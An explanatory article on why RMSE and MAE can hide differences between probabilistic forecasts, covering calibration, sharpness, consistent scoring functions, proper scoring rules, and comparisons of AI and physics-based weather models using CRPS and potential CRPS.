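# Why RMSE and other point-accuracy metrics can hide differences in the quality of probabilistic forecasts

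## What RMSE and MAE measure, and what they leave out

A point forecast predicts a single number for a quantity not yet known, such as tomorrow's electricity price or the level of a drug in a patient's blood six hours after a dose. A probabilistic forecast gives a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to all the values the quantity might take. Forecasters usually grade point forecasts by their typical distance from the outcomes, most often with root mean squared error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE). They often grade probabilistic forecasts with the same two measures, after reducing each distribution to one number. This discards the distribution's information about risk, so two forecasts can have the same RMSE but assign very different probabilities to an event such as a large loss.

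Quantiles are the easiest way to work with a predictive distribution. The quantile at level τ is the value q for which P(Y ≤ q) = τ, where Y is the uncertain outcome. The 0.5 quantile is the median, and the outcome should exceed the 0.9 quantile one time in ten. Two quantiles define an interval. For example, the central 90% interval runs from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile, and a forecaster who states it expects nine outcomes in ten to fall inside.

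Now suppose a forecaster has issued n point forecasts x₁, …, xₙ, and the outcomes y₁, …, yₙ have come in. The two measures are

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² ]

MAE = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

RMSE and MAE are both in the units of the outcome, and lower is better. RMSE gives more weight to large misses, as a worked example in the textbook chapter *Error measures* shows. Monthly demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecast is always 11, and the other follows the alternation but is 0.5 too low every month. The second forecast is better on both measures, 0.5 against 1. If demand in one month is 20 instead of 10 and the forecasts stay the same, the second forecast still has the better MAE, 1.5 against 1.8, but its RMSE is worse, 3.35 against 3.00, because its largest miss is slightly bigger.

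Researchers and businesses often grade forecasts by squared or absolute error. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) counted the error measures used in every article in the 2008 volumes of leading journals that reported an average forecast score. Of 63 such articles in *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 used squared error and 8 used absolute error. Of 32 in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, 21 used squared error and 10 used absolute error. Gneiting also compared four surveys of businesses and organisations. In the earliest, published in 1982, squared error was the most common measure, with 27% of respondents, but in the three later ones absolute and percentage errors were both more common than squared error.

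### Why the stated spread drops out

A short piece of algebra explains what RMSE can and cannot pick up. Let the outcome Y have mean μ and variance Var(Y), and let x be any point forecast. Split the error into two parts, x − Y = (x − μ) + (μ − Y), and square it:

(x − Y)² = (x − μ)² + 2(x − μ)(μ − Y) + (μ − Y)²

Then average over everything Y might do. In the middle term x − μ is a constant and μ − Y averages to zero, so the term vanishes. The average of (μ − Y)² is the variance, by definition. That leaves

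E(x − Y)² = Var(Y) + (x − μ)²

The expected squared error of a forecast x is the variance of the outcome plus (x − μ)², the squared distance between x and the outcome's true mean μ. No forecaster can reduce the variance, and it is the same for everyone who predicts that outcome, so only the second term differs between forecasters. The best possible report is therefore the mean, and the best possible RMSE is the outcome's standard deviation. The formula does not include the variance that a forecaster stated. Two forecasters who report the same means will have the same RMSE on any set of data, even if their distributions differ in other ways.

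RMSE is still a valid measure of how well forecasts estimate the mean. Each outcome has its own mean, given what a forecaster could have known at the time, and over many cases a forecaster with better information about those means will have a lower RMSE. RMSE becomes misleading when people use it to judge the whole forecast.

MAE has the same limitation with the median in place of the mean. Imagine raising the point forecast x by a tiny step. The error grows by that step for every outcome below x and shrinks by it for every outcome above. The average error therefore stops falling when half the probability lies on each side, which is the median m. Away from the median the loss is

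E|x − Y| = E|m − Y| + 2 ∫ (F(t) − ½) dt, with t running from m to x

where F(t) is the true probability that the outcome is at most t. The first term is again a floor that all forecasters share. The second depends on the number reported and on the true distribution, and again the forecaster's own stated spread does not come into it.

Scoring a probabilistic forecast with RMSE or MAE requires choosing a single number to represent the distribution, and current work differs on which to use. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose time-series models, computes squared error from the predictive mean. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) computes MAE from the median. *Optimal Transport Dropout for Structured Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) uses the predictive mean for both measures and warns that a small value of either is no evidence of a correct spread. For models that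 produce only point forecasts, the choice is made in training. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that a point forecaster trained on squared error typically predicts means, and one trained on absolute error predicts medians.

### Three forecasters who tie

Suppose an outcome follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Three forecasters all correctly predict a normal distribution with mean 0, but they state different standard deviations. The calibrated forecaster states 1, the wide forecaster 2 and the narrow forecaster 0.5.

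| Forecaster | Stated standard deviation | RMSE | MAE | Stated 90% interval | Outcomes inside it | Stated chance of an outcome above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −1.64 to 1.64 | 90% | 2.3% |
| Wide | 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −3.29 to 3.29 | 99.9% | 15.9% |
| Narrow | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.82 to 0.82 | 59% | 0.003% |

Each forecaster reports 0 as the point forecast, so each gets an RMSE of 1.00 and an MAE of 0.80 (the average distance of a standard normal variable from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80). No point forecast could score lower on either metric.

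The two forecasters estimate risk very differently. An outcome above 2 happens about once in 44 tries, but the wide forecaster expects it once in 6 and the narrow forecaster once in about 30,000. Suppose a user wants to hold a reserve that the outcome will exceed only 1% of the time. The correct reserve is 2.33. The narrow forecaster's estimate is 1.16, which outcomes exceed about 12% of the time, and the wide forecaster's is 4.65, twice what is needed. If running short is worse for the user than holding too much, or the reverse, the choice of forecaster matters a great deal, and neither RMSE nor MAE helps the user make it.

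The three forecasters differ in calibration and sharpness. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The calibrated forecaster's 90% interval holds 90% of outcomes, while the narrow forecaster's holds 59% and the wide forecaster's holds 99.9%. Holding too many outcomes is as much a failure as holding too few, because a user who asked for 90% got something else. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distribution is. It doesn't depend on the outcomes, so it can be checked before any arrive, while checking calibration requires a record of both forecasts and outcomes. The narrow forecaster is the sharpest, with a 90% interval 1.64 wide, against 3.29 for the calibrated forecaster and 6.58 for the wide one.

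A forecast needs both calibration and sharpness. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a sharp but uncalibrated forecast "is not trustworthy", and a calibrated one can still be uninformative. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) give the rule that many forecasters now follow, which is to make the distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

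Their simulation shows why the rule has two parts. On each of 10,000 occasions, it drew a mean from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation 1. An ideal forecaster knew the mean and stated the true distribution. A "climatological" forecaster always issued the long-run distribution, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Their 90% intervals had nearly the same coverage, 90.0% for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological one, but the ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, with a width of 3.29 against 4.65. RMSE would also distinguish the two, because they report different means. The identity above gives an RMSE of 1.00 for the ideal forecaster and √2, or 1.41, for the climatological one.

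RMSE does not detect a forecaster's failure to adjust the spread from day to day. Suppose the mean is always 0, but half the days are calm, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and half are turbulent, with a standard deviation of 1.28. The average variance is still 1. A forecaster who knows which kind of day is coming and one who states a standard deviation of 1 every day both have an RMSE of 1.00. The constant forecaster's 90% interval even has overall coverage of just under 90%. But it contains 99% of outcomes on calm days and only 80% on turbulent ones, which are presumably the days the user worries about. A user can learn from RMSE how large errors have been on average, but not on which days to expect large ones.

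A common graphical check for calibration also shows how forecasts are miscalibrated. It is a histogram of the probability that each forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gneiting and colleagues note that a hump in the middle indicates distributions that are too wide, and that a U shape often indicates ones that are too narrow. Half of the probabilities should fall between 0.25 and 0.75, but in the running example 82% of the wide forecaster's would, and only 26% of the narrow forecaster's.

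### Skew and tails

So far the forecasts have shared a shape. When they do not, RMSE can hide that too.

Gneiting's paper on point forecasts uses a volatile asset value, generated as the square of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance σ². Its distribution is strongly right-skewed, with a mean of σ² and a median of only 0.455σ². When σ is 1, one forecaster might state exactly this distribution and another a normal distribution with the same mean, 1, and the same variance, 2. Both report a mean of 1, so both get an RMSE of 1.41. Yet the normal forecast puts 24% of its probability on negative values, which cannot occur. Its 0.99 quantile is 4.29, which the outcome exceeds nearly 4% of the time, while the true 0.99 quantile is 6.63.

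MAE does separate this pair if each forecaster reports a median. The skewed forecast has a median of 0.455 and an MAE of 0.86, while the normal forecast has a median of 1 and an MAE of 0.97. As *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) notes, squared and absolute error usually have different best point forecasts when a distribution is skewed, so two forecasts that tie on RMSE can differ on MAE. But the MAEs differ here because the medians differ, and two forecasts can share both a mean and a median and still differ in the tails.

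A fourth forecaster of the standard normal outcome states a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. This distribution is symmetric but has heavier tails than the normal. Its mean, median and standard deviation all match the truth, so its RMSE and MAE equal those of the true distribution, and comparing standard deviations would not reveal the difference either. However, this forecaster expects the outcome to exceed 5.90 one time in a thousand, while the true level is 3.09. Anyone who used the forecast to plan for such rare events would prepare for an outcome almost twice as large as necessary. If the forecast were normal and the outcome heavy-tailed, the same user would prepare for one that was far too small.

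A distribution can also have two peaks. In Great Britain, electricity companies that supply or use a different amount of power than they contracted settle the difference at an "imbalance price". This price behaves differently when the grid is short of power than when it has a surplus, so Stylpnopoulos, Browell and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting*, model it as a mixture of two normal distributions, one for each state of the grid, each weighted by the predicted chance of its state. The mean of such a mixture lies between the two centres and may be a price that hardly ever occurs, but forecasting the mean still minimises RMSE. The team evaluated its forecasts on their quantiles, calibration and sharpness.

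### An experiment with idealised fields

In one test case from weather research, very different forecasts tie exactly. Skok and Pic (2026), in *A Dataset of One-Dimensional Idealized Probabilistic Fields*, built artificial forecasts along a line of 101 positions, where the variable at each position can range from 0 to 100. The observed value is about 50 everywhere except for a smooth bump that rises to about 70 around position 25.

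The limiting experiment compared two forecasts. At every position, one put all its probability on 50, and the other made every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. Both have a mean of 50 throughout, so mean squared error ranks them equal, and both have a median of 50, so MAE would too. Distributional scores, for which lower is better, clearly favored the certain forecast. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole distribution at each position with the outcome, was 4.63 for the certain forecast and 9.06 for the uniform one. The energy score, a related measure that evaluates the line as a whole, was 81.07 and 102.20.

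The forecast with no uncertainty scored best on CRPS even though it ruled out the bump entirely, because most of the line sits at about 50 and CRPS penalizes spread there. The logarithmic score, which depends on the probability assigned to the value that occurred, would reverse the order because the certain forecast gave the bump no probability. The experiment is good evidence that squared error does not distinguish between these forecasts, but weaker evidence about which of them a user should prefer.

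A second experiment in the same paper varied only the spread. All five forecasts had a mean of 50 at every position and a mean squared error of 65.07, but their CRPS ranged from 4.39 for the best to 9.94 for the worst. The best was widest at the left of the line, where the bump was, and grew narrower to the right. The worst had two peaks, at 25 and 75, and so gave little probability to values near 50. Skok and Pic then repeated the scoring with 1,000-member ensembles, which are sets of simulated outcomes that weather centres use to represent a distribution. Random sampling variation moved the ensemble means slightly off 50, so the mean squared errors ranged from 61.74 to 64.61, and the two-peaked forecast, the worst by CRPS, had the lowest.

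These constructed cases show that such ties can happen, but not how often they do. Forecasters who accept the problem propose different remedies. Some would keep point metrics but name the target in advance, such as a mean or a particular quantile, and use the metric that fits it. Others would score the whole predictive distribution, and still others would score a forecast by the losses from decisions people make with it. They disagree about how much of the distribution a score should cover and whether the person scoring can know beforehand what the forecast is for.

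## The case for point metrics matched to a stated target

Many users of forecasts need a single number, such as how much stock to order or what figure to put in a budget. Gneiting thinks forecasts should ideally be probabilistic, but lists decision making, market rules, reporting requirements, communication and tradition as reasons why people still issue point forecasts. On this view, the ties in the last section are not a flaw in RMSE. It measures how well a forecaster estimates the mean, so users who want the mean can rely on it. Those who want something else should ask for that and grade the answers with a metric that fits.

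Forecasters are seldom told which feature of their predictive distribution to report. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), whom Gneiting quotes, point out that people ask forecasters for a "best prediction" without defining "best". Three economists who share one predictive distribution for next year's growth might then report its mean, its median and a low quantile, and squared error would rank them as if they differed in skill. Murphy and Daan (1985) had already proposed giving the forecaster a "directive", for example to forecast the expected value, and choosing a measure that the forecaster minimises by following it. Gneiting's alternative is to announce the metric beforehand and let each forecaster work out the best number to report under it.

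### A contest without a directive

Gneiting simulated what can happen when nobody names the target. The quantity to forecast each day is the volatile asset value from the last section, Y = Z², where σ² is the variance of the normal variable Z. The variance follows the rule

σ²(today) = 0.20 Z²(yesterday) + 0.75 σ²(yesterday) + 0.05

so a large move raises the next day's variance, and the effect then fades. Three forecasters compete over 100,000 days. The statistician knows the rule and the current σ², and reports σ², which is the true mean. The optimist reports 5 every day, and the pessimist reports 0.05. A fourth forecaster, added afterwards, knows everything the statistician knows and also which metric the judges will use.

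| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error divided by outcome | Absolute error divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician who knows the metric | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Squared error ranks the first three sensibly because the statistician reports the mean. But on absolute error, the pessimist, who knows nothing about the day's conditions, narrowly beats the statistician.

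The reason is that the distribution is skewed, with its median well below its mean. The outcome falls below the mean on 68% of days, so the statistician's report is usually too high. The pessimist's is usually too low, and the two have about the same expected absolute error. On a day when σ² is 1, it is 0.968 for the statistician's report of 1 and 0.962 for the pessimist's report of 0.05. The statistician had all the information needed to win but reported the mean, when the median minimizes expected absolute error.

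Absolute percentage error divides the error by the outcome. A forecast between zero and the outcome can never be wrong by more than 100%, while one above the outcome can be wrong by any percentage. Because the outcome is often close to zero on this asset, lower reports get better expected scores, so the fourth forecaster reports 0.0000000001 every day and scores 1.00. Dividing by the forecast instead favours high reports, so the optimist beats the statistician, and the best report is 2.366σ².

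Percentage error was the most common measure in the three later business surveys that Gneiting compared, used by 52%, 45% and 44% of respondents. A firm that grades its demand forecasts by percentage error gives its staff a reason to forecast low. Gneiting also notes that the US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by five measures, including RMSE and mean absolute percentage error. These two measures have different targets, so no estimate can be best on both.

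### Which metric fits which target

A scoring function S(x, y) gives the penalty when a forecaster reports x and y occurs. It is consistent for a feature of the distribution, such as the mean, if

E S(t, Y) ≤ E S(x, Y)

for every distribution that Y might have, where t is the value of that feature and x is any other report. In other words, nobody can expect to gain by reporting something else. The function is strictly consistent if every report that lacks the feature does worse on average. A feature is elicitable if it has at least one strictly consistent scoring function.

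The mean is elicitable, and under mild conditions its consistent scoring functions are exactly the Bregman functions

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

Here φ can be any convex function, meaning one whose graph never falls below its tangents. The penalty is the height of φ at y above the tangent drawn at x. Averaged over Y, the penalty for reporting x exceeds the penalty for reporting the mean μ by φ(μ) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(μ − x). This difference is the height of φ at μ above the same tangent, so it cannot be negative, and no report has a lower expected penalty than μ.

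Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Up to a constant factor, no other Bregman function depends only on the size of the error. For positive quantities, φ(x) = −log x gives y/x − log(y/x) − 1, which financial volatility forecasters call QLIKE.

Squared error and QLIKE both target the mean but can still rank imperfect forecasters differently. If the true mean is 2, reporting 1 raises the expected squared error by 1, and reporting 4 raises it by 4. Under QLIKE the increases are 0.31 and 0.19, so the report of 4 scores better. Naming the mean as the target guarantees that the true mean gets the best expected score, but it doesn't determine how other reports rank.

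Quantiles are elicitable too. The usual choice for the quantile at level τ is the pinball loss:

S(x, y) = τ (y − x) if y is above x

S(x, y) = (1 − τ)(x − y) if y is at or below x

At τ = 0.9, pinball loss penalizes a forecast that is too low nine times as much per unit as one that is too high. Raising the report x slightly adds 1 − τ per unit to the loss if the outcome is at or below x, which has probability F(x), and subtracts τ per unit otherwise. As with absolute error, the best report is the point where these effects balance in expectation, when F(x) = τ. At τ = 0.5 the two penalties are equal and pinball loss is half the absolute error, so absolute error suits the median. Replacing x and y in the pinball loss with g(x) and g(y), for any increasing function g, gives the other consistent scoring functions for a quantile.

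Pinball loss separates the calibrated, wide and narrow forecasters who tied on RMSE and MAE in the last section. At τ = 0.99, their expected losses are 0.027, 0.047 and 0.072. The best argument for matched point metrics is that a user who needed a reserve that outcomes exceed 1% of the time could have asked for that number and found the calibrated forecaster without scoring a whole distribution. The right τ depends on the costs of running short and of holding too much.

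Some features of a distribution have no consistent scoring function. A feature can have one only if, whenever two distributions share a value of the feature, every mixture of them also has that value. Variance fails this condition because a quantity certain to be 0 and a quantity certain to be 1 both have variance 0, but a coin toss between them has variance 0.25. So when the variance is the only number reported, no metric can reliably give the true variance a better score, on average, than other values. Expected shortfall, a measure of average loss on the worst days in finance, fails for a similar reason.

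### When the test is also the training target

A directive works only if every contestant tries to follow it, and in weather forecasting some do not. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, while the AI models that now rival them learn from decades of past weather. *SAFE* (2025) describes RMSE as the preeminent metric for these AI models and notes that its square is often their training objective. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) warn in *WP-MIP* that this may give AI models a significant but "potentially superficial" advantage.

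The advantage comes from smoothing. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive it for a single variable. Let the outcome Y have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the forecast X have mean 0, standard deviation s and correlation ρ with Y. Then

E(X − Y)² = s² + 1 − 2sρ

For a given correlation ρ, RMSE is smallest when the forecast's relative variability s equals ρ, so an imperfect model minimizes its RMSE by varying less than the weather does. If ρ is 0.5, a forecast with realistic variability (s = 1) has an RMSE of 1.00, and one with half the variability has an RMSE of 0.87. When nothing is predictable (ρ = 0), a forecast with realistic variability has an RMSE of 1.41, and a constant forecast (s = 0) has an RMSE of 1.00.

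Mean squared error penalizes position errors most heavily for small features. A model that predicts a storm in slightly the wrong place is penalized once for the storm it put where there was none and again for the one it missed, which meteorologists call the double penalty. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives the penalty for shifting a wave of amplitude A sideways as A²(1 − cos δ), where δ is the shift as an angle of the wave's cycle. For small shifts, the penalty grows with the square of the wavenumber, the number of waves that fit around the globe. The formula gives a penalty about 1,300 times as large for a 50 km error in a storm system with wavenumber 200 as for the same error in a planetary wave with wavenumber 5. At wavenumber 200, 50 km is about a quarter of a wavelength, so the penalty is about A², twice the penalty for leaving the wave out altogether.

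If the user wants the mean of tomorrow's weather, the smooth forecast is the better answer. But *Learning to Advect* (2026) notes that HRES, the leading physics-based forecast, aims instead at realistic weather maps, and its variability matches that of the real atmosphere. HRES is the high-resolution run of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Two well-known AI models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, come close to the reduced variability that squared error favours. Comparing them with HRES by RMSE therefore compares estimates of the mean with samples of possible weather.

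Subich and colleagues found that smoothing in GraphCast's five-day forecasts removed at least a quarter of the real variability at scales finer than about 1,250 km. They then trained the model further with a modified loss that scores the amplitude of weather patterns separately from their correlation with the truth. The retrained model had realistic variability down to about 160 km, below which it produced too much. For Hurricane Ian in 2022, both versions placed the storm within about 125 km five days ahead, but the original made it unrealistically weak. When the team grouped forecasts from successive starting times into small ensembles, retraining consistently improved CRPS, which scores the whole distribution, but barely changed the RMSE of the ensemble average.

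McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found the same pattern across national weather centres. Their project compared ten-day forecasts from 122 starting dates in 2024. By day ten, every AI entry had too little wind energy at scales below about 2,000 km. The China Meteorological Administration's AI model had the lowest temperature RMSE beyond day seven, but it was also the smoothest, with too little energy at scales below about 8,000 km. Some centres also entered hybrids, which are physics-based models that an AI forecast steers at large scales. The hybrids recovered much of the small-scale variability, but their RMSE was 0.1 to 0.2 kelvin higher than that of the AI forecasts that steered them, which the team attributes to the recovered variability.

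A model can also lose its lead when the metric changes. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES on 2018 weather. GraphCast had the lowest RMSE for single forecasts, and its lead grew with forecast length. They then built an ensemble for each model from nine forecasts of the same moment, started 12 hours apart. On CRPS the three were virtually tied, and Pangu-Weather was best at many lead times for one standard measure of upper-air pressure.

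### The potential CRPS

In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) accept the objection that announcing a loss function in advance may give AI models an unfair advantage, because they can train on it and physics-based models cannot. They still consider advance announcement the better procedure in general. For cases where it treats models unequally, they propose the potential CRPS, which measures the information in a point forecast regardless of which feature of the distribution the forecast represents.

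The calculation first uses isotonic distributional regression to turn each model's point forecasts into distributions. From past pairs of forecasts and outcomes, this method finds the distributions with the lowest possible average CRPS, provided that a higher forecast never leads to a lower distribution. Suppose a model forecast 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the outcomes were 2, 5, 3 and 6. The forecast of 1 becomes a distribution with all its probability on 2, and the forecast of 4 becomes one with all its probability on 6. The forecast of 2 had a higher outcome than the forecast of 3, so the method pools them and gives both the same distribution, with half the probability on 3 and half on 5.

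The potential CRPS is the average CRPS of these distributions. Here the outer two cases score 0 and the middle two score 0.5 each, so the average is 0.25, in the units of the outcome. The forecasts affect this score only through their order, so forecasts of 10, 20, 30 and 40 would also score 0.25, though their RMSE would be 23.3 instead of 1.87.

Gneiting and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each depends on a weather state W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. Outcomes tend to be larger and more variable when W is high. Four models all take the exact value of W as input but output different numbers.

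| What the model reports | RMSE | MAE | Pinball loss at 0.9 | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean of the outcome given W | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median given W | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 0.9 quantile given W | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

Each of the three ordinary metrics gives its best score to the report that it fits, as the theory of consistent scoring functions predicts. The potential CRPS is the same for all four reports, because each rises with W and so carries the same information. When the team used the same forecasts to predict the square of the outcome, the 0.9 quantile scored best on all three ordinary metrics, simply because its numbers were larger. All four still tied on the potential CRPS.

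The test on real data used forecasts from WeatherBench 2, a public archive, with two forecasts a day through 2020 at 29,040 points around the globe. The team compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES on surface pressure, temperature and wind from one to ten days ahead. All three models started from the same ECMWF analysis of the atmosphere and were checked against it. GraphCast had the best potential CRPS for every variable at every lead time, so its lead does not depend on scoring with its own training loss. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind but lost to it on temperature. The potential CRPS of HRES also closely matched the actual CRPS of ECMWF's operational ensemble, so the measure is a fair guide to the quality of the probabilistic forecast that a weather centre could build from a model.

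This seems to conflict with the near-tie that Brenowitz and colleagues found. The studies used different years and variables, but their methods also treat smoothing differently. An ensemble of GraphCast's forecasts scores worse because those forecasts vary too little. Brenowitz and colleagues also found that training a model on several time steps at once, as was done with GraphCast, damages the calibration of its ensemble. Isotonic regression does not depend on how much the forecasts vary, and it fits a suitable spread afterwards. GraphCast probably does contain more information about the coming weather, but anyone who uses its raw output loses some of it.

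The main weakness of the potential CRPS is that it describes what a forecast could achieve after correction. This is useful to a weather service that corrects raw output before publishing it, but much less useful to someone who acts on the raw number. The correction is also graded on the same outcomes it was fitted to. Its distributions contain only values seen before, so they assign zero probability to a new record when they are applied to new weather.

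### Records, and the effect of scoring only the extreme days

Record-breaking weather has produced the sharpest disagreement over AI models, and much of it is about targets. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts only when a record was broken, and found that HRES beat the AI models. Gneiting had shown that weighting a scoring function by the outcome changes its target. If squared error counts only when the outcome exceeds a threshold, the best forecast is the mean of the outcomes above that threshold, however unlikely they were beforehand. A forecaster who predicted a record every day would do well, because false alarms would not count. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

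Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, scored models on every day, whether or not a record occurred, using a version of the potential CRPS that counts only the part of each distribution beyond the existing record. In the results based on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which the AI models had trained, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. In a parallel test on 2022 records, with every model starting from and checked against the same analysis, HRES was best at short lead times and had no consistent advantage at longer ones. The AI models forecast records less often than HRES did, so their errors were mostly misses, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms. The team attributes the changes in ranking mainly to miscalibration, and much less to differences in how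 well the models tell one situation from another.

Newer AI models largely avoid the dispute by issuing distributions. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that probabilistic AI systems beat leading physics-based ones on most of the variables and lead times it examined, even for values beyond the local historical record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) finds the same for record-breaking heat. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) states that the research frontier has moved to probabilistic prediction, and it reports both the RMSE of the ensemble mean and the CRPS. Gneiting and colleagues consider a mismatch between training and test metrics much less of a concern for such models, because all strictly proper scores for distributions reward the sharpest forecast that is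 still calibrated.

### What a matched metric leaves out

Even a point metric matched to its target evaluates only that target. Gneiting proved that any consistent scoring function can also score distributions, by first reducing each one to the target feature. No forecast then has a better expected score than the true distribution, but every distribution that shares its value of the feature has the same expected score.

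Like RMSE, pinball loss at a single quantile level can miss errors elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose the outcome is standard normal, but a forecaster states a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.57. The forecast's 0.99 quantile is 2.33, which is correct, so its pinball loss at that level equals that of the true distribution. Yet it puts the chance of an outcome above 0 at 96%, when the true chance is 50%. The forecast is adequate for a user who needs only a reserve with a 1% chance of being exceeded, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether to expect a gain or a loss.

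Matching the metric to the target therefore depends on knowing the target before the forecasts are submitted. For contests with several targets, Gneiting recommends letting entrants submit a separate number for each. Each added quantile rules out some of the ways a bad distribution can score the same as a good one, and an organiser who kept adding quantiles would end up asking for the whole distribution.

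## The case for scoring the whole distribution

Gneiting, Raftery and the statistician Philip Dawid would ask for the whole distribution from the start. Dawid argued in 1984 that forecasts should be probabilistic and should be judged only by comparing them with what happened, regardless of how they were made. A user who needs a mean or a quantile can calculate it from the distribution, so nobody has to name the target in advance. The goal is still the sharpest distribution that is calibrated. To rank forecasters, an evaluator needs a single number that reflects both calibration and sharpness, which a proper scoring rule provides.

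### Why a scoring rule has to be proper

A scoring rule S(F, y) gives the penalty when a forecaster states the distribution F and the outcome is y. The rule is proper if

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y)

for all distributions F and G, where Y is an outcome drawn from G. A forecaster who believes G then expects to do at least as well by stating G as by stating anything else. The rule is strictly proper if G is the only distribution with the lowest expected score. Squared error of the predictive mean is proper but not strictly proper, since every distribution with the right mean ties for first place.

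A scoring rule can look sensible and still be improper. Suppose the penalty is minus the density that the forecast gave to the outcome, so lower scores are better. If the outcome is standard normal, a forecaster who states a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s has an expected score of −0.399/√(1 + s²). This is −0.282 for the true value, s = 1, but −0.357 for s = 0.5, and it keeps improving as s shrinks towards 0, so a forecaster who knows the true distribution would score best by claiming near-certainty.

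Improper scores can distort real evaluations. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) used 16,015 records of sea-level pressure forecasts for the Pacific Northwest, each made 48 hours ahead with a five-member ensemble. The RMSE of the ensemble mean was 3.30 millibars, but the typical spread of the members was only 2.13, so the ensembles were too narrow. Gneiting and Raftery turned each ensemble into a normal distribution, multiplied its standard deviation by a factor r, and found the r with the best average score. The best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four proper scores, but 0.05 under the density score above and 0.02 under another improper score, the probability within one millibar of the outcome. A factor of 0.05 means claiming a typical standard deviation of about 0.1 millibars for forecasts with an RMSE of 3.30.

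A yes-or-no event shows what makes a rule proper. Let the true chance of rain be p and the stated chance q. The Brier score is (q − 1)² if it rains and q² if it does not, so its expected value is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

An honest forecaster, who reports q = p, has an expected score of p(1 − p), which forms an arch when plotted against p. For a fixed q, the expected score is a straight line in p that touches the arch at p = q and lies above it everywhere else, so misreporting always worsens the expected score. Proper scoring rules in general have this geometry, with the honest forecaster's expected score as the arch. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy (1956) with the general characterization for finitely many outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery with the complete one.

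### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is

LogS(F, y) = −log f(y)

where f is the density of the forecast. It differs from the improper density score only in the logarithm, which makes very low densities extremely costly. If the true density is g, a forecaster who states f has an expected score above the honest one by E log(g(Y)/f(Y)), a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It cannot be negative, because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, and it is zero only if f and g agree.

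When forecasts arrive one after another, a forecaster's logarithmic scores sum to minus the logarithm of the joint density they gave to the whole record. The difference between two forecasters' totals therefore measures how strongly the record favours one over the other. The statistician I. J. Good, who discussed the score in 1952, called this the weight of evidence.

The logarithmic score uses only the forecast density at the observed outcome, so the rest of the distribution affects the score only because densities must integrate to one. Bernardo showed in 1979 that, under regularity conditions, every proper score with this property is the logarithmic score, up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the outcome.

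The logarithmic score needs a density, so it cannot evaluate a forecast that is a single number. Forecasters can also game it when the data take only certain values, such as temperatures recorded to one decimal. By putting extremely high, narrow spikes of density on those values, they can drive the score down without limit. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem came up in a 2005 forecasting challenge.

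### The continuous ranked probability score

CRPS avoids densities by using the cumulative distribution F(x), the stated probability that the outcome will be at most x. Its definition is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome was at most x and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the integrand is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x", and the integral adds these up over all thresholds.

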